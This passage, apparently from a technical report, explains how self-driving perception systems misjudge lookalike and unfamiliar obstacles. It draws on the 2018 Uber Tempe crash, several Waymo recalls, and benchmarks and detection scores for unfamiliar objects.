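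Ordinary paint on the ground can also produce false obstacles. Nguyen and colleagues collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements, and ran examples through six networks that estimate depth from a single image. All six produced solid structure on flat or nearly flat surfaces. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly rendered the road as flat when given the whole image, but produced obstacles on it when given only a cropped part. A truck that blocks much of a camera's view could remove context in a similar way.

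Some lookalikes are natural objects. In July 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video in which the car mistook a low, yellowish moon for a yellow traffic light. AI Incident Database's *Incident 145* records his complaint that the car wanted to keep slowing down. The car was using FSD, a Level 2 system, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* (2021). A traffic-light lens 30 centimeters across looks as large as the moon from about 34 meters away. The car's motion could have distinguished them, because at 15 m/s a light at that distance would appear to grow at a rate of 44% per second, while the moon would stay the same size.

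In 2021 a Model 3 on Autopilot followed a truck at about 80 mph, and the car's display showed a continuous stream of traffic lights moving toward it. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* explains that the truck was carrying real traffic lights, which were switched off. The software recognized them correctly, but it probably treated each one as fixed to the roadside, as nearly all traffic lights are, and so kept adding new lights to its map as the truck moved. Better distance measurements would have confirmed that the lights were there without showing that they were cargo.

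Owners have reported similar errors with billboards and Burger King signs, according to Levin in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*. These reports come from owners' clips of 2021 software, and people seldom post videos of the software working correctly, so we can't tell from them how common the errors were or whether they persist.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

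The dispute over sensors began long before Rober's video. Elon Musk defends cameras partly by arguing that people also drive by sight. Road builders present most of the information drivers need visually, through signal colors, the words on signs and lane lines. A car must be able to interpret images whatever other sensors it has, so supporters of cameras see little reason to build a second system around lidar.

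They can also argue that failures on lookalikes come from weak training rather than weak cameras. The video shows the painted wall expanding as the car approaches, the phantom detector worked from a camera, and the Cybertruck stopped. Cheap sensors let a company equip more cars and record more rare scenes, which may help it train the next version. When additional sensors give conflicting readings, they also bring back the trade-off between missed obstacles and needless braking.

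This is a serious argument, but it depends on developers finding the situations in which a network fails to use information that is in the image. It is weaker in fog and glare, when the information is missing from the image. The open federal investigation of FSD concerns those conditions.

Supporters of using several types of sensor reply that each type fails for different physical reasons. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* describes image-recognition software that mistook life-size pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists. Cognata, a maker of driving simulators, found the error. Its chief executive, Danny Atsmon, pointed out that pictures can fool a camera, lidar misses glass, and radar detects little besides metal.

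Lidar would show the pictured cyclists as part of one flat surface. It would show Rober's wall as a solid obstacle even if no such wall had appeared in the training data, and it would receive no echo from the moon. This weakens the second premise of the central argument, that learned systems are reliable only near their training data, because lidar's distance measurements do not depend on training. However, the software that interprets those measurements is usually learned. In one simulated test, a driving model with lidar also failed when it encountered a wall carrying a picture.

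Lidar also has limitations. Its pulses pass through clean glass, and a mirror can reflect them away from the sensor, so the surface may be missing from the data or appear at the wrong distance. Fog and spray scatter the pulses. Points are also sparse at long range. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, its points are about 17 centimeters apart at 100 meters, so a small object may return only a few. Atsmon acknowledges that lidar also cannot distinguish a red signal from a green one.

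Stereo cameras also struggle with glass. In a second test by Yao and colleagues, RAFT-Stereo was off by more than five pixels for 47 percent of the pixels on transparent objects, compared with 9 percent elsewhere. The foam and fabric in Rober's wall reflect radio waves poorly, so a car with both cameras and radar might also have driven through it.

Lidar has the clearer advantage with a painted wall, because it does not depend on whether a network has learned to use motion. It helps less with a stop sign pictured on a billboard, because a real stop sign is also a flat printed panel. Lidar can show only that the pictured sign is part of a larger surface.

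### Whether such pictures fool people

People misjudge depth too. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025) describes the Ponzo illusion, in which two identical bars between converging lines appear to differ in length, and a slope illusion, in which two connected slopes both run downhill but one seems to climb. Single-image networks and people rely on some of the same clues, so a picture that misleads one may well mislead the other.

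People also combine clues to distance that MonoDepth did not combine. In experiments that van Dijk and de Croon summarize, people judged distance partly by how far an object lay below eye level and partly by its apparent size, even when they did not know its true size.

A driver should be able to see a painted wall expand as it gets closer. If the painted car looks like a real one 1.8 meters wide and 90 meters away, it spans 0.02 radians, and at an expansion rate of 0.5 per second its image widens by 0.01 radians per second. Researchers commonly put the threshold for noticing an approach at about 0.003 radians per second. However, the driver would need to notice earlier than the software. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and the same braking, a driver at 15 m/s needs about 39 meters to stop, so a driver who started to react at 30 meters would still hit the wall at about 39 km/h.

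Many people would probably notice the wall's edges, its supports or a shadow from much farther away. But Rober and Paul both knew the wall was there, and neither tested an unsuspecting driver. Nassi and colleagues invite readers of their project page to judge a projected person for themselves. Most will see at once that it is a projection, but they don't have to decide while driving at 40 mph.

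## Obstacles the system has no category for

A painted wall causes errors in a camera's distance estimates. Other objects are plainly visible and return clear lidar and radar echoes, but still cause trouble because the software has no suitable category for them or keeps switching them between several categories.

### How a label affects braking

The probabilities from a closed-set classifier always add up to one, and they depend only on the differences between its raw scores. Suppose a classifier's only categories are vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian. A bathtub in the road resembles none of them, so its scores are only 2, 1 and 0.5. The formula given earlier yields 63 percent for vehicle, 23 percent for bicycle and 14 percent for pedestrian. Scores of 12, 11 and 10.5 would produce the same percentages, although they would mean a much stronger resemblance to all three. The calculation discards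 how weak the match was overall, which was a useful sign that the object was strange.

Developers can add a category called "other", but the network has to learn it from examples too, and no collection of odd objects covers everything that can end up on a road. They can also compute a separate score for how unfamiliar something is, but this causes some false alarms.

The system uses an object's label to predict its path, and the planner reacts to the predicted path, so a wrong label can prevent braking even when the sensors have measured the object's position correctly.

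### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with a prototype driverless system, and the operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

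Two of the car's three types of sensor detected the woman in good time. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and the lidar 0.4 seconds later. She becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before the impact.

Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a bicyclist, a pedestrian or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its category, such as following the lane. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an object labeled "other", treated the object as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

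| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
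| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognized, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; gradual slowdown begins |

The label "pedestrian" never appears. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. To predict that such a person would cross, it needed their measured speed and a label that stayed the same.

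The resets caused much of the failure. A single position contains no information about speed, so each time the software relabeled the walking woman, it treated her as stationary until it had collected more positions. A rough calculation suggests that software that extended the line between her earlier positions could have predicted the conflict 3.9 seconds before the car arrived, without knowing what she was. At the first detection she was about 10 feet from the median curb, and 1.7 seconds later she was entering the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the curb, so she was walking at nearly 6 feet per second. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in about 2.3 seconds and step into the car's lane 1.6 seconds before the car arrived. The recorded data place her partly in that lane 1.5 seconds before it arrived.

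### The suppressed braking and the operator

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and let it build up by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the cap took 1.4 seconds. Under both limits, a car traveling at 45 mph needs about 42 meters to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed.

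The system then delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless maneuvers. The delay gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when it began. After that second, the system still could not avoid a collision within its limits, and its design did not allow hard braking just to make an impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

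The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two companies expected their radars to interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, also found on a closed course that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

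The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on that trip looking toward the bottom of the center console. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

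An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, according to the investigators, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In a police re-enactment under the same lighting, an officer could see a stand-in from 637 feet. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so an ordinary driver might have needed to be closer to see her.

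Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The company trained its operators for such encounters but did not design its software to account for them.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing between junctions. It also removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times as fast, and permitted emergency braking even when it could only reduce the impact speed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through the revised software and found that it would have recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking in time. Because engineers had studied this crash before running the simulation, the result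 shows that they fixed the known fault, but it is much weaker evidence that the software would handle other unfamiliar objects. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then its tests ran at no more than 25 mph.

### The pickup towed at an angle

Waymo's cars are a better test of driverless operation because no one sits behind the wheel. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's rearmost wheels pointed to one side, so it traveled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. An empty Waymo car in that lane came up from behind and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second empty Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured no one.

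Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) gives a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks as the cause. The mismatch led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly, which means the cars had detected the pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo filed for its recall of 444 vehicles, gives the same cause and adds the detail about the wheels. Neither document describes the incorrect prediction. The software may have expected the pickup to move in the direction it was pointing and leave the lane.

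Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and finished on January 12, 2024, but it has not published what the update changed. A software fix can reach a whole fleet within weeks, but identical cars also tend to make identical mistakes, as the second collision shows. A human driver may well judge a tow truck correctly even if the driver ahead misjudged it.

An editor's note in The Autopian's *Two Self-Driving Waymo Taxis Get Confused By A Pickup Being Towed Backwards* argues that no human driver would have been confused, because everyone has seen towed cars. Other drivers probably did pass this pickup safely, though nobody appears to have counted them. If the editor is right, people do better here because towed cars are familiar to them, so the case doesn't show how they would handle something new.

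### The pole in the alley

On May 21, 2024, an empty driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles as a result. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions under which such a collision could happen. The pole had to be in the car's intended path, with no other object nearby that the car would avoid. The perception system had to give the pole a low "damage score", and the stored map had to lack a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.

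The car had detected the pole, since it gave the pole a damage score. The filing does not define this score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. If so, the error was in estimating the harm of hitting the pole, not in judging its position or motion.

The map probably explains why the error had not caused trouble earlier. Most utility poles stand behind a curb, and a hard edge on the map would keep the car away from them whatever their score. In an alley, a pole can stand directly beside the pavement with no curb. Within about two weeks, Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and similar permanent objects, and added the missing edges to its maps. The map update helps only where Waymo has mapped a pole, so the car would have to rely on the software alone to avoid a pole-like object that appeared overnight.

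### Gates and chains

The largest of the three recalls concerned chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and mentions 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. NHTSA had cited seven of them when it asked Waymo for information, and Waymo reported nine more.

Waymo attributed these collisions to how its system detected the barrier or how it responded after detecting it. That description could apply equally to a chain that the sensors barely registered and a gate that the planner predicted would open. Waymo says its November 7, 2024, software release made such collisions much less likely, but it does not describe the change. The last listed collision happened on December 11, after the release but before every car had it, and the filing does not include that car's software version.

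By then these crashes were part of a wider federal inquiry, NHTSA's *Investigation PE24016*, which began in May 2024 and also covered collisions with parked vehicles and apparent violations of traffic rules. A month later, in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA told Waymo that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid" and asked how the software handles normally stationary objects that are moving, such as cargo on a trailer. The remark about competent drivers is an expert judgment, not a measurement of how often people hit chains. NHTSA closed the case in July 2025, citing the recalls over the pole and the barriers, as Voice of Nigeria's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions* reports.

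### Marking space as occupied

Software can detect some obstacles without identifying them by dividing the space around the car into small cells and estimating how likely each is to contain something. Roboticists have used such occupancy grids since the 1980s. In 2022 Tesla presented a neural network that estimates occupancy from camera images.

With lidar, the method can work by updating the odds that each cell is occupied. A pulse that bounces back from a cell raises the odds, and a pulse that passes through lowers them. Suppose a cell above the road starts at odds of 1 to 99, and each return multiplies the odds by 9. After three returns the odds are 729 to 99, a probability of 88 percent. The result is the same whether the cell contains part of a van or part of a bathtub.

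The same arithmetic shows why thin objects are difficult. If a chain hangs across the cell, one pulse may hit it while five pass above and below. The odds then change by a factor of

9 ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 0.04

so the cell appears emptier than it did before the scan. Smaller cells reduce the problem, but each receives fewer pulses and the computer has many more of them to process. At a distance the chain may receive no pulses at all. If a lidar's rows of beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are 3.5 centimeters apart at 20 meters, and a chain one centimeter thick could hang between two of them.

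Low objects are hard to distinguish from the road. To detect a plank on the pavement, the software needs an accurate estimate of the pavement's height. At 80 meters, an error of 0.1 degrees in the estimated slope makes the height estimate wrong by 14 centimeters, more than the thickness of most planks.

Soft and harmless objects raise a different difficulty, because the grid can be correct and still cause bad driving. A plastic bag, a cloud of steam or a tuft of grass may occupy a cell without endangering anyone. Let q be the probability that an object is dangerous to hit, H the cost of hitting a dangerous one and S the cost of braking hard for nothing. Braking has the lower expected cost when

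q > S / (S + H)

If hitting a dangerous object is 200 times as bad as stopping needlessly, a car should brake whenever the chance that an object is dangerous exceeds about 0.5 percent. If one in every 100 unidentified shapes on a freeway is dangerous, a car that follows this rule and knows nothing more about the shapes should brake for all of them, and 99 of every 100 stops will be needless. Each needless stop could surprise the driver behind. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times, although needless braking may not have caused those collisions.

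A car can do better by estimating how hard or heavy an object is, or by slowing gently while it gathers more data. Waymo's damage score probably served a similar purpose. But estimating these properties requires some of the recognition that the grid was supposed to avoid, and a wrong estimate can lead to a collision, as with the pole in Phoenix.

A basic grid also records only where things are now. More advanced versions estimate a velocity for each cell, which allows short-term predictions without labeling the object. In Tempe, the cells containing the woman and her bicycle would have shown steady movement toward the car's lane. In Phoenix, the cells containing the pickup would have shown forward movement with the tow truck, whichever way the pickup was pointing. Categories still help with longer-term predictions, because a child standing at the curb, unlike a mailbox, may step into the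 road.

Some occupancy estimates also depend heavily on training. A lidar return is a direct measurement, but a network that infers occupancy from images can fail when the images are unfamiliar, just as depth networks fail on painted surfaces.

### Missing categories or wrong predictions

None of these cases is a clear example of a missing category. Uber's software had a category for pedestrians and another for unknown objects. Its classifier failed to settle on a label, perhaps because a person pushing a bicycle shares features with two categories. But the fatal consequences came from the software's rules for handling an uncertain label. More training data might have made the label more stable, but it would not have changed the rule that made the software ignore earlier positions.

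The cars detected the towed pickup as a vehicle but predicted its path wrongly. The error with the pole was probably a wrong prediction of harm, combined with an incomplete map. The gates and chains are the most likely to involve a missing or poorly learned category, but Waymo's explanation also allows for the cars having detected a barrier and responded wrongly. Waymo's later recall over closed freeway construction zones, filed with NHTSA (2026), concerns how familiar objects were arranged.

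These cases therefore give limited support to the premise that learned systems are reliable only near their training data. The towed pickup fits the premise best, if a learned module made the prediction, which Waymo has not confirmed. The Tempe crash fits it less well because it was largely a failure of explicit design.

Crash records may also understate how often detectors miss objects they have no category for. The records include a missed object only if the car hits it, and a detector can miss a strange object beside the road many times without anyone noticing. The detectors that Ilyas and colleagues tested missed many unfamiliar objects, but they used only images, so a car that also has lidar may still detect many of them.

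## Measuring whether a scene is unfamiliar

A wrong label does less harm if the software can detect that the label is doubtful. A car that detected how poorly a bathtub matched "vehicle" could slow down, keep its distance or contact remote staff. The central argument depends on the assumption that a vehicle that misreads a scene will act badly in it, which would often be false if the vehicle had a reliable warning of this kind. Researchers have developed many scores meant to rise when an input is unlike the training data.

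### Scores from the classifier's own output

The simplest score is the highest of the classifier's probabilities, known as the maximum softmax probability:

MSP = max(p_1, …, p_n)

The software flags an object as unfamiliar if its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is below a chosen threshold. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) computes 1 − MSP for every pixel of a camera image to map doubtful regions.

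As the bathtub example in the previous section showed, a weak match and a strong one can produce the same probabilities, and therefore the same MSP. The energy score, which *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) writes out in full, keeps the information that the probabilities discard:

E = −T · log(exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_n/T))

Here log is the natural logarithm and T is a constant, usually 1. A strongly negative energy means a strong match to at least one category. The bathtub's energy is −2.5, while the much stronger match with the same probabilities has an energy of −12.5.

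The following invented scores show how the two measures behave in a classifier with three categories.

| Object | Raw scores (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian) | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 12, 4, 3 | 99.95% (vehicle) | −12.0 |
| Bathtub | 2, 1, 0.5 | 63% (vehicle) | −2.5 |
| Armchair | 6, 1, 0.5 | 99% (vehicle) | −6.0 |
| Tiger | 3, 2, 11 | 99.95% (pedestrian) | −11.0 |

If the software flags everything with an MSP below 90 percent, it catches only the bathtub. The armchair's score for "vehicle" is only half the car's, but it is 5 points higher than the armchair's score for the next category, which is enough to give the armchair an MSP of 99 percent. If the software instead flags everything with an energy above −8, it catches the armchair too.

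With T = 1, the two scores are related by log(MSP) = z_max + E, where z_max is the highest raw score. Familiar objects tend to have a higher z_max and a lower E, so these differences largely cancel out in the MSP. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example of a familiar and an unfamiliar image with MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but clearly different energies.

Neither score identifies the tiger as unfamiliar. Training adjusts the raw scores only on known objects, so an unknown object that shares a few features with one of them can still score high. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a real case in which a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, marked a tiger as "person" with high confidence. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) shows the same failure with lidar, where a network labeled a chair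 on the road "other-vehicle" with a high raw score. The energy would probably have looked normal too, because it depends largely on the highest raw score.

Developers can also train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the scene is unfamiliar. This works only if the networks make different mistakes.

### Artificial outliers and stored prototypes

Another remedy is to show the network strange objects during training and penalize it for labeling them confidently. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes two versions. Outlier exposure pushes the probabilities for a strange object toward equality, which would be a third each in the example above. Energy-based training pushes the object's energy above a margin m with the penalty

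max(0, m − E)²

With a margin of −5, the penalty is 0 for the bathtub, 1 for the armchair and 36 for the tiger, so training would change the network most in response to the objects it was most confidently wrong about.

Photographs of strange objects on roads are scarce, so researchers make their own. Ilyas and colleagues had ChatGPT list objects that would be unusual in a street and used an image generator to add them to driving photographs. A second model checked the results, because the generator sometimes redrew a car instead of replacing it. The researchers then trained a detector with one extra category for everything unfamiliar.

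Training with artificial outliers helped a detector in two tests, but in different ways. With only ordinary training, the detector put a box around 142 of 557 road obstacles in the first test, counting boxes with any label. Outlier training raised this to 474, but false detections also rose, from 144 to 471. In the second test, which had 731 more varied objects, the detector found slightly fewer after outlier training, 419 instead of 445, but false detections fell from 6,772 to 1,222.

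For lidar, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raise random patches of road in recorded scans to form irregular lumps, and train the network to flag them. Such methods help the software recognize more things as strange, but it still depends on its training. Ilyas and colleagues note that performance drops when the training outliers don't resemble the strange objects in the test.

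Comparison with stored prototypes takes a different approach. A network turns each part of a scene into a list of numbers, called features, before it assigns a label. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ProOOD*, store a running average of these features for each category, as its prototype. A simple unfamiliarity score is then

u = 1 − max_k cos(x, c_k)

where x is the new object's features, c_k is the prototype of category k, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. If the tiger's closest prototype is "pedestrian", with a cosine of 0.6, its unfamiliarity is 0.4 even though the classifier gives that label 99.95 percent.

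Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to occupancy prediction, where an earlier method labeled a piece of clothing as a bicyclist. Their full score also uses prototypes built from confident predictions within the current scene. An average over few examples is unreliable, so the method uses a stored prototype only when its category has enough examples that resemble one another.

Comparing a scene with the training data can also flag harmless differences. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) found that methods relying on statistics of the training photographs did badly on unfamiliar road surfaces. One method falsely flagged about 11,000 regions in 327 images, more than 30 per image.

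### How researchers score the detectors

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold:

detection rate = unfamiliar items flagged ÷ all unfamiliar items

false-alarm rate = familiar items flagged ÷ all familiar items

The same detector can have very different detection and false-alarm rates depending on whether it classifies pixels, lidar points, objects or whole driving decisions. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates.

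AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a random unfamiliar item gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. Guessing yields 50 percent and perfect separation 100 percent. FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the single threshold where the detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar items.

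Blum and colleagues consider AUROC unsuitable when unfamiliar items are rare, because even a tiny false-alarm rate among millions of familiar pixels can produce more false alarms than correct detections. They prefer average precision, which is the share of flagged items that are really unfamiliar, averaged over the range of detection rates.

### What the road-anomaly datasets contain

Fishyscapes, which Blum and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from European cities. In one part, they pasted animals, furniture, boats and aircraft into 1,030 of these photographs and added artificial fog to some. Another part has 375 real photographs of mostly small objects, taken in side streets, industrial areas and parking lots. A third part is updated every three months with new objects from the web, so that developers cannot tune their methods to a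 fixed set.

SegmentMeIfYouCan uses only real photographs. Its anomaly test has 100 photographs from the web with 26 kinds of object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, which can appear anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle test has 327 photographs with 31 kinds of object on the road ahead, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Some of these photographs were taken at night or in snow. Chan and colleagues keep the correct answers for both tests hidden and score the submissions themselves.

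*Spotting the Unexpected* adds lidar. Nekrasov and colleagues made 70 recordings of strange objects while driving past them in a car with eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar. For 68 of the recordings, they placed the objects themselves on quiet roads and drove no faster than 50 km/h. The other two show objects they came across on public roads. The scores cover only objects within 50 meters that return at least five lidar points. Fifty meters is ample for stopping from 50 km/h, but the car in the earlier example needed 69 meters to stop from 100 km/h.

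All three datasets are small compared with the variety of real roads. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticizes the older camera datasets for including too little bad weather and too few kinds of scene. Chan and colleagues warn that good results on their benchmark are not enough to certify a system for road use.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The scores have improved a lot. The table compares early results with the best recent ones, using the camera methods listed by Mu and colleagues and the lidar methods listed by Li and colleagues. OoDDINO and PixOOD are camera methods from other research groups.

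| Test | Method | Average precision | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | MSP, 2021 | 28.0% | 72.0% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | LARAD, 2026 | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | MSP, 2021 | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | OoDDINO, 2025 | 94.5% | 0.05% |
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | LARAD, 2026 | 98.0% | 0.04% |
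| Fishyscapes, real objects | PixOOD, 2026 | 93.6% | 0.5% |
| Spotting the Unexpected, lidar | Three networks compared, 2025 | 5.2% | 58.1% |
| Spotting the Unexpected, lidar | Li and colleagues, 2026 | 61.3% | 3.3% |

These figures count pixels or lidar points, and the SegmentMeIfYouCan and lidar results come from tests with hidden answers.

No camera method is best on every dataset. PixOOD has the best result on the real Fishyscapes photographs, but its false-alarm rate on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies is 54 percent. LARAD does very well on those anomalies, but its false-alarm rate on the real Fishyscapes photographs is 11.6 percent. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker Fishyscapes result to its reliance on the surrounding scene, which makes it less sensitive to tiny, isolated obstacles. An engineer who picked a method by its score on one dataset could therefore badly misjudge its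 performance on another.

A good pixel-level score can also hide missed objects, because large objects contribute most of the pixels. In the 2021 obstacle test, the best method had a pixel-level average precision of 85 percent but missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, even though Chan and colleagues required an overlap of only slightly more than a quarter between the marked region and the obstacle to count it as found.

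The gap is clearer in the lidar results. Li and colleagues' method has a nearly perfect AUROC of 99.3 percent, but only a few dozen of the roughly 100,000 points in a scan belong to strange objects. If 50 do, a threshold that catches 95 percent of them also flags about 3,300 ordinary points. When the researchers grouped flagged points into objects at a setting they chose, the method correctly outlined about 26 percent of the strange objects. An outline counted as correct if it overlapped the object by more than half. Their published scores imply about three false or badly outlined objects for every two correct ones.

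The choice of outliers also made a large difference in their training experiments. Training on real objects that annotators had left without a category, such as trash bins and parking meters, gave an average precision of 2 percent on the validation recordings, compared with 67 percent for training on artificial lumps alone. The researchers think that the real objects included too few kinds, so the network learned to recognize bins and meters rather than unfamiliar objects in general.

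In these tests, "unfamiliar" means only that an object is missing from the list of driving categories. LARAD starts from a large vision network already trained on a broad collection of images, probably including many animals and pieces of furniture, so a sheep is hardly new to it. LARAD therefore weakens the second premise of the central argument, that learned systems are reliable only near their training data, mainly by broadening the training data. It provides less evidence about objects that no earlier collection contained.

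Processing speed also matters because the car keeps moving while a method analyzes each image. LARAD takes 0.07 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, while the slowest method in its comparison takes 0.37 seconds on different hardware. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 2 meters in 0.07 seconds and about 10 meters in 0.37 seconds.

### Rare hazards and frequent false alarms

Most images in the obstacle test contain one obstacle or more, but most stretches of road contain none. Suppose one driving decision in 100,000 involves an unknown hazard, and a detector catches 95 percent of these hazards while raising one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary decisions. In 100,000 decisions there will be on average 0.95 true alarms and about 100 false ones:

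99,999 × 0.001 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 105 false alarms per true alarm

Therefore, about 1 in 106 alarms is real. If the car makes one such decision per second, it meets a hazard about once every 28 hours of driving and raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

Catching the remaining 5 percent of hazards would hardly change the ratio of false alarms to true ones. To get one false alarm per true alarm, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 105,000, which is a hundred times lower. The percentages in the results table can't show whether any current method achieves this, because they are calculated over pixels and points instead of decisions. A small patch of false pixels in the car's path could make it brake, though a few false pixels may have no effect.

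Requiring alarms on two consecutive images would reduce false alarms, but by less than if the two checks were independent, because a shadow or a patch of new asphalt that looks strange in one image usually still looks strange in the next. Requiring a different type of sensor to agree may provide a more independent check.

The car's response to an alarm also matters. An alarm with a 0.94 percent chance of being real exceeds the 0.5 percent braking threshold from the previous section's example, so a car following that rule would brake at every alarm, and 105 of every 106 stops would be needless. Passengers would not tolerate this for long. A gentler response, such as easing off the accelerator, disrupts the ride much less when the alarm is false and gives the car more time to examine the scene, though it may not be enough when the obstacle is already near.

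### Unexpected braking in Teslas

Tesla owners have complained about needless braking for years. In 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected deceleration in about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars, which have driver assistance but are not driverless. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the inquiry on July 2, 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard and a substantial drop in incidents.

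Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in early 2022. NHTSA had about 300 reports when it opened the inquiry. It counted 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It also found that the braking did not move cars sideways in their lanes or shorten the gap to the vehicle behind enough to lead to a collision.

This is evidence that a company can greatly reduce the problem of false braking in a large fleet. However, the complaint counts don't measure the rate of false braking, because owners may stop reporting a fault they have become used to, and the cars have grown older. The closure also doesn't show how the detection rate changed. Engineers can reduce false alarms by improving the detector or by making it less sensitive, but a less sensitive detector would also miss more real hazards. Complaints about needless braking can't show which happened,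 because they don't include cases where the car missed an obstacle and the driver avoided it.

The reports also don't show that unfamiliar objects caused the braking. A shadow, an overpass or an ordinary truck in the next lane could have caused it. But the case shows why a manufacturer would hesitate to connect a sensitive anomaly detector directly to the brakes.

### Strange objects and strange meanings

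A score computed for each pixel or object can easily miss what is strange about the earlier case of a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. The truck and the lights can each score as perfectly familiar, but their combination is unusual. The lidar dataset doesn't test such cases, since Nekrasov and colleagues excluded unusual situations like collisions and unexpected behavior by drivers.

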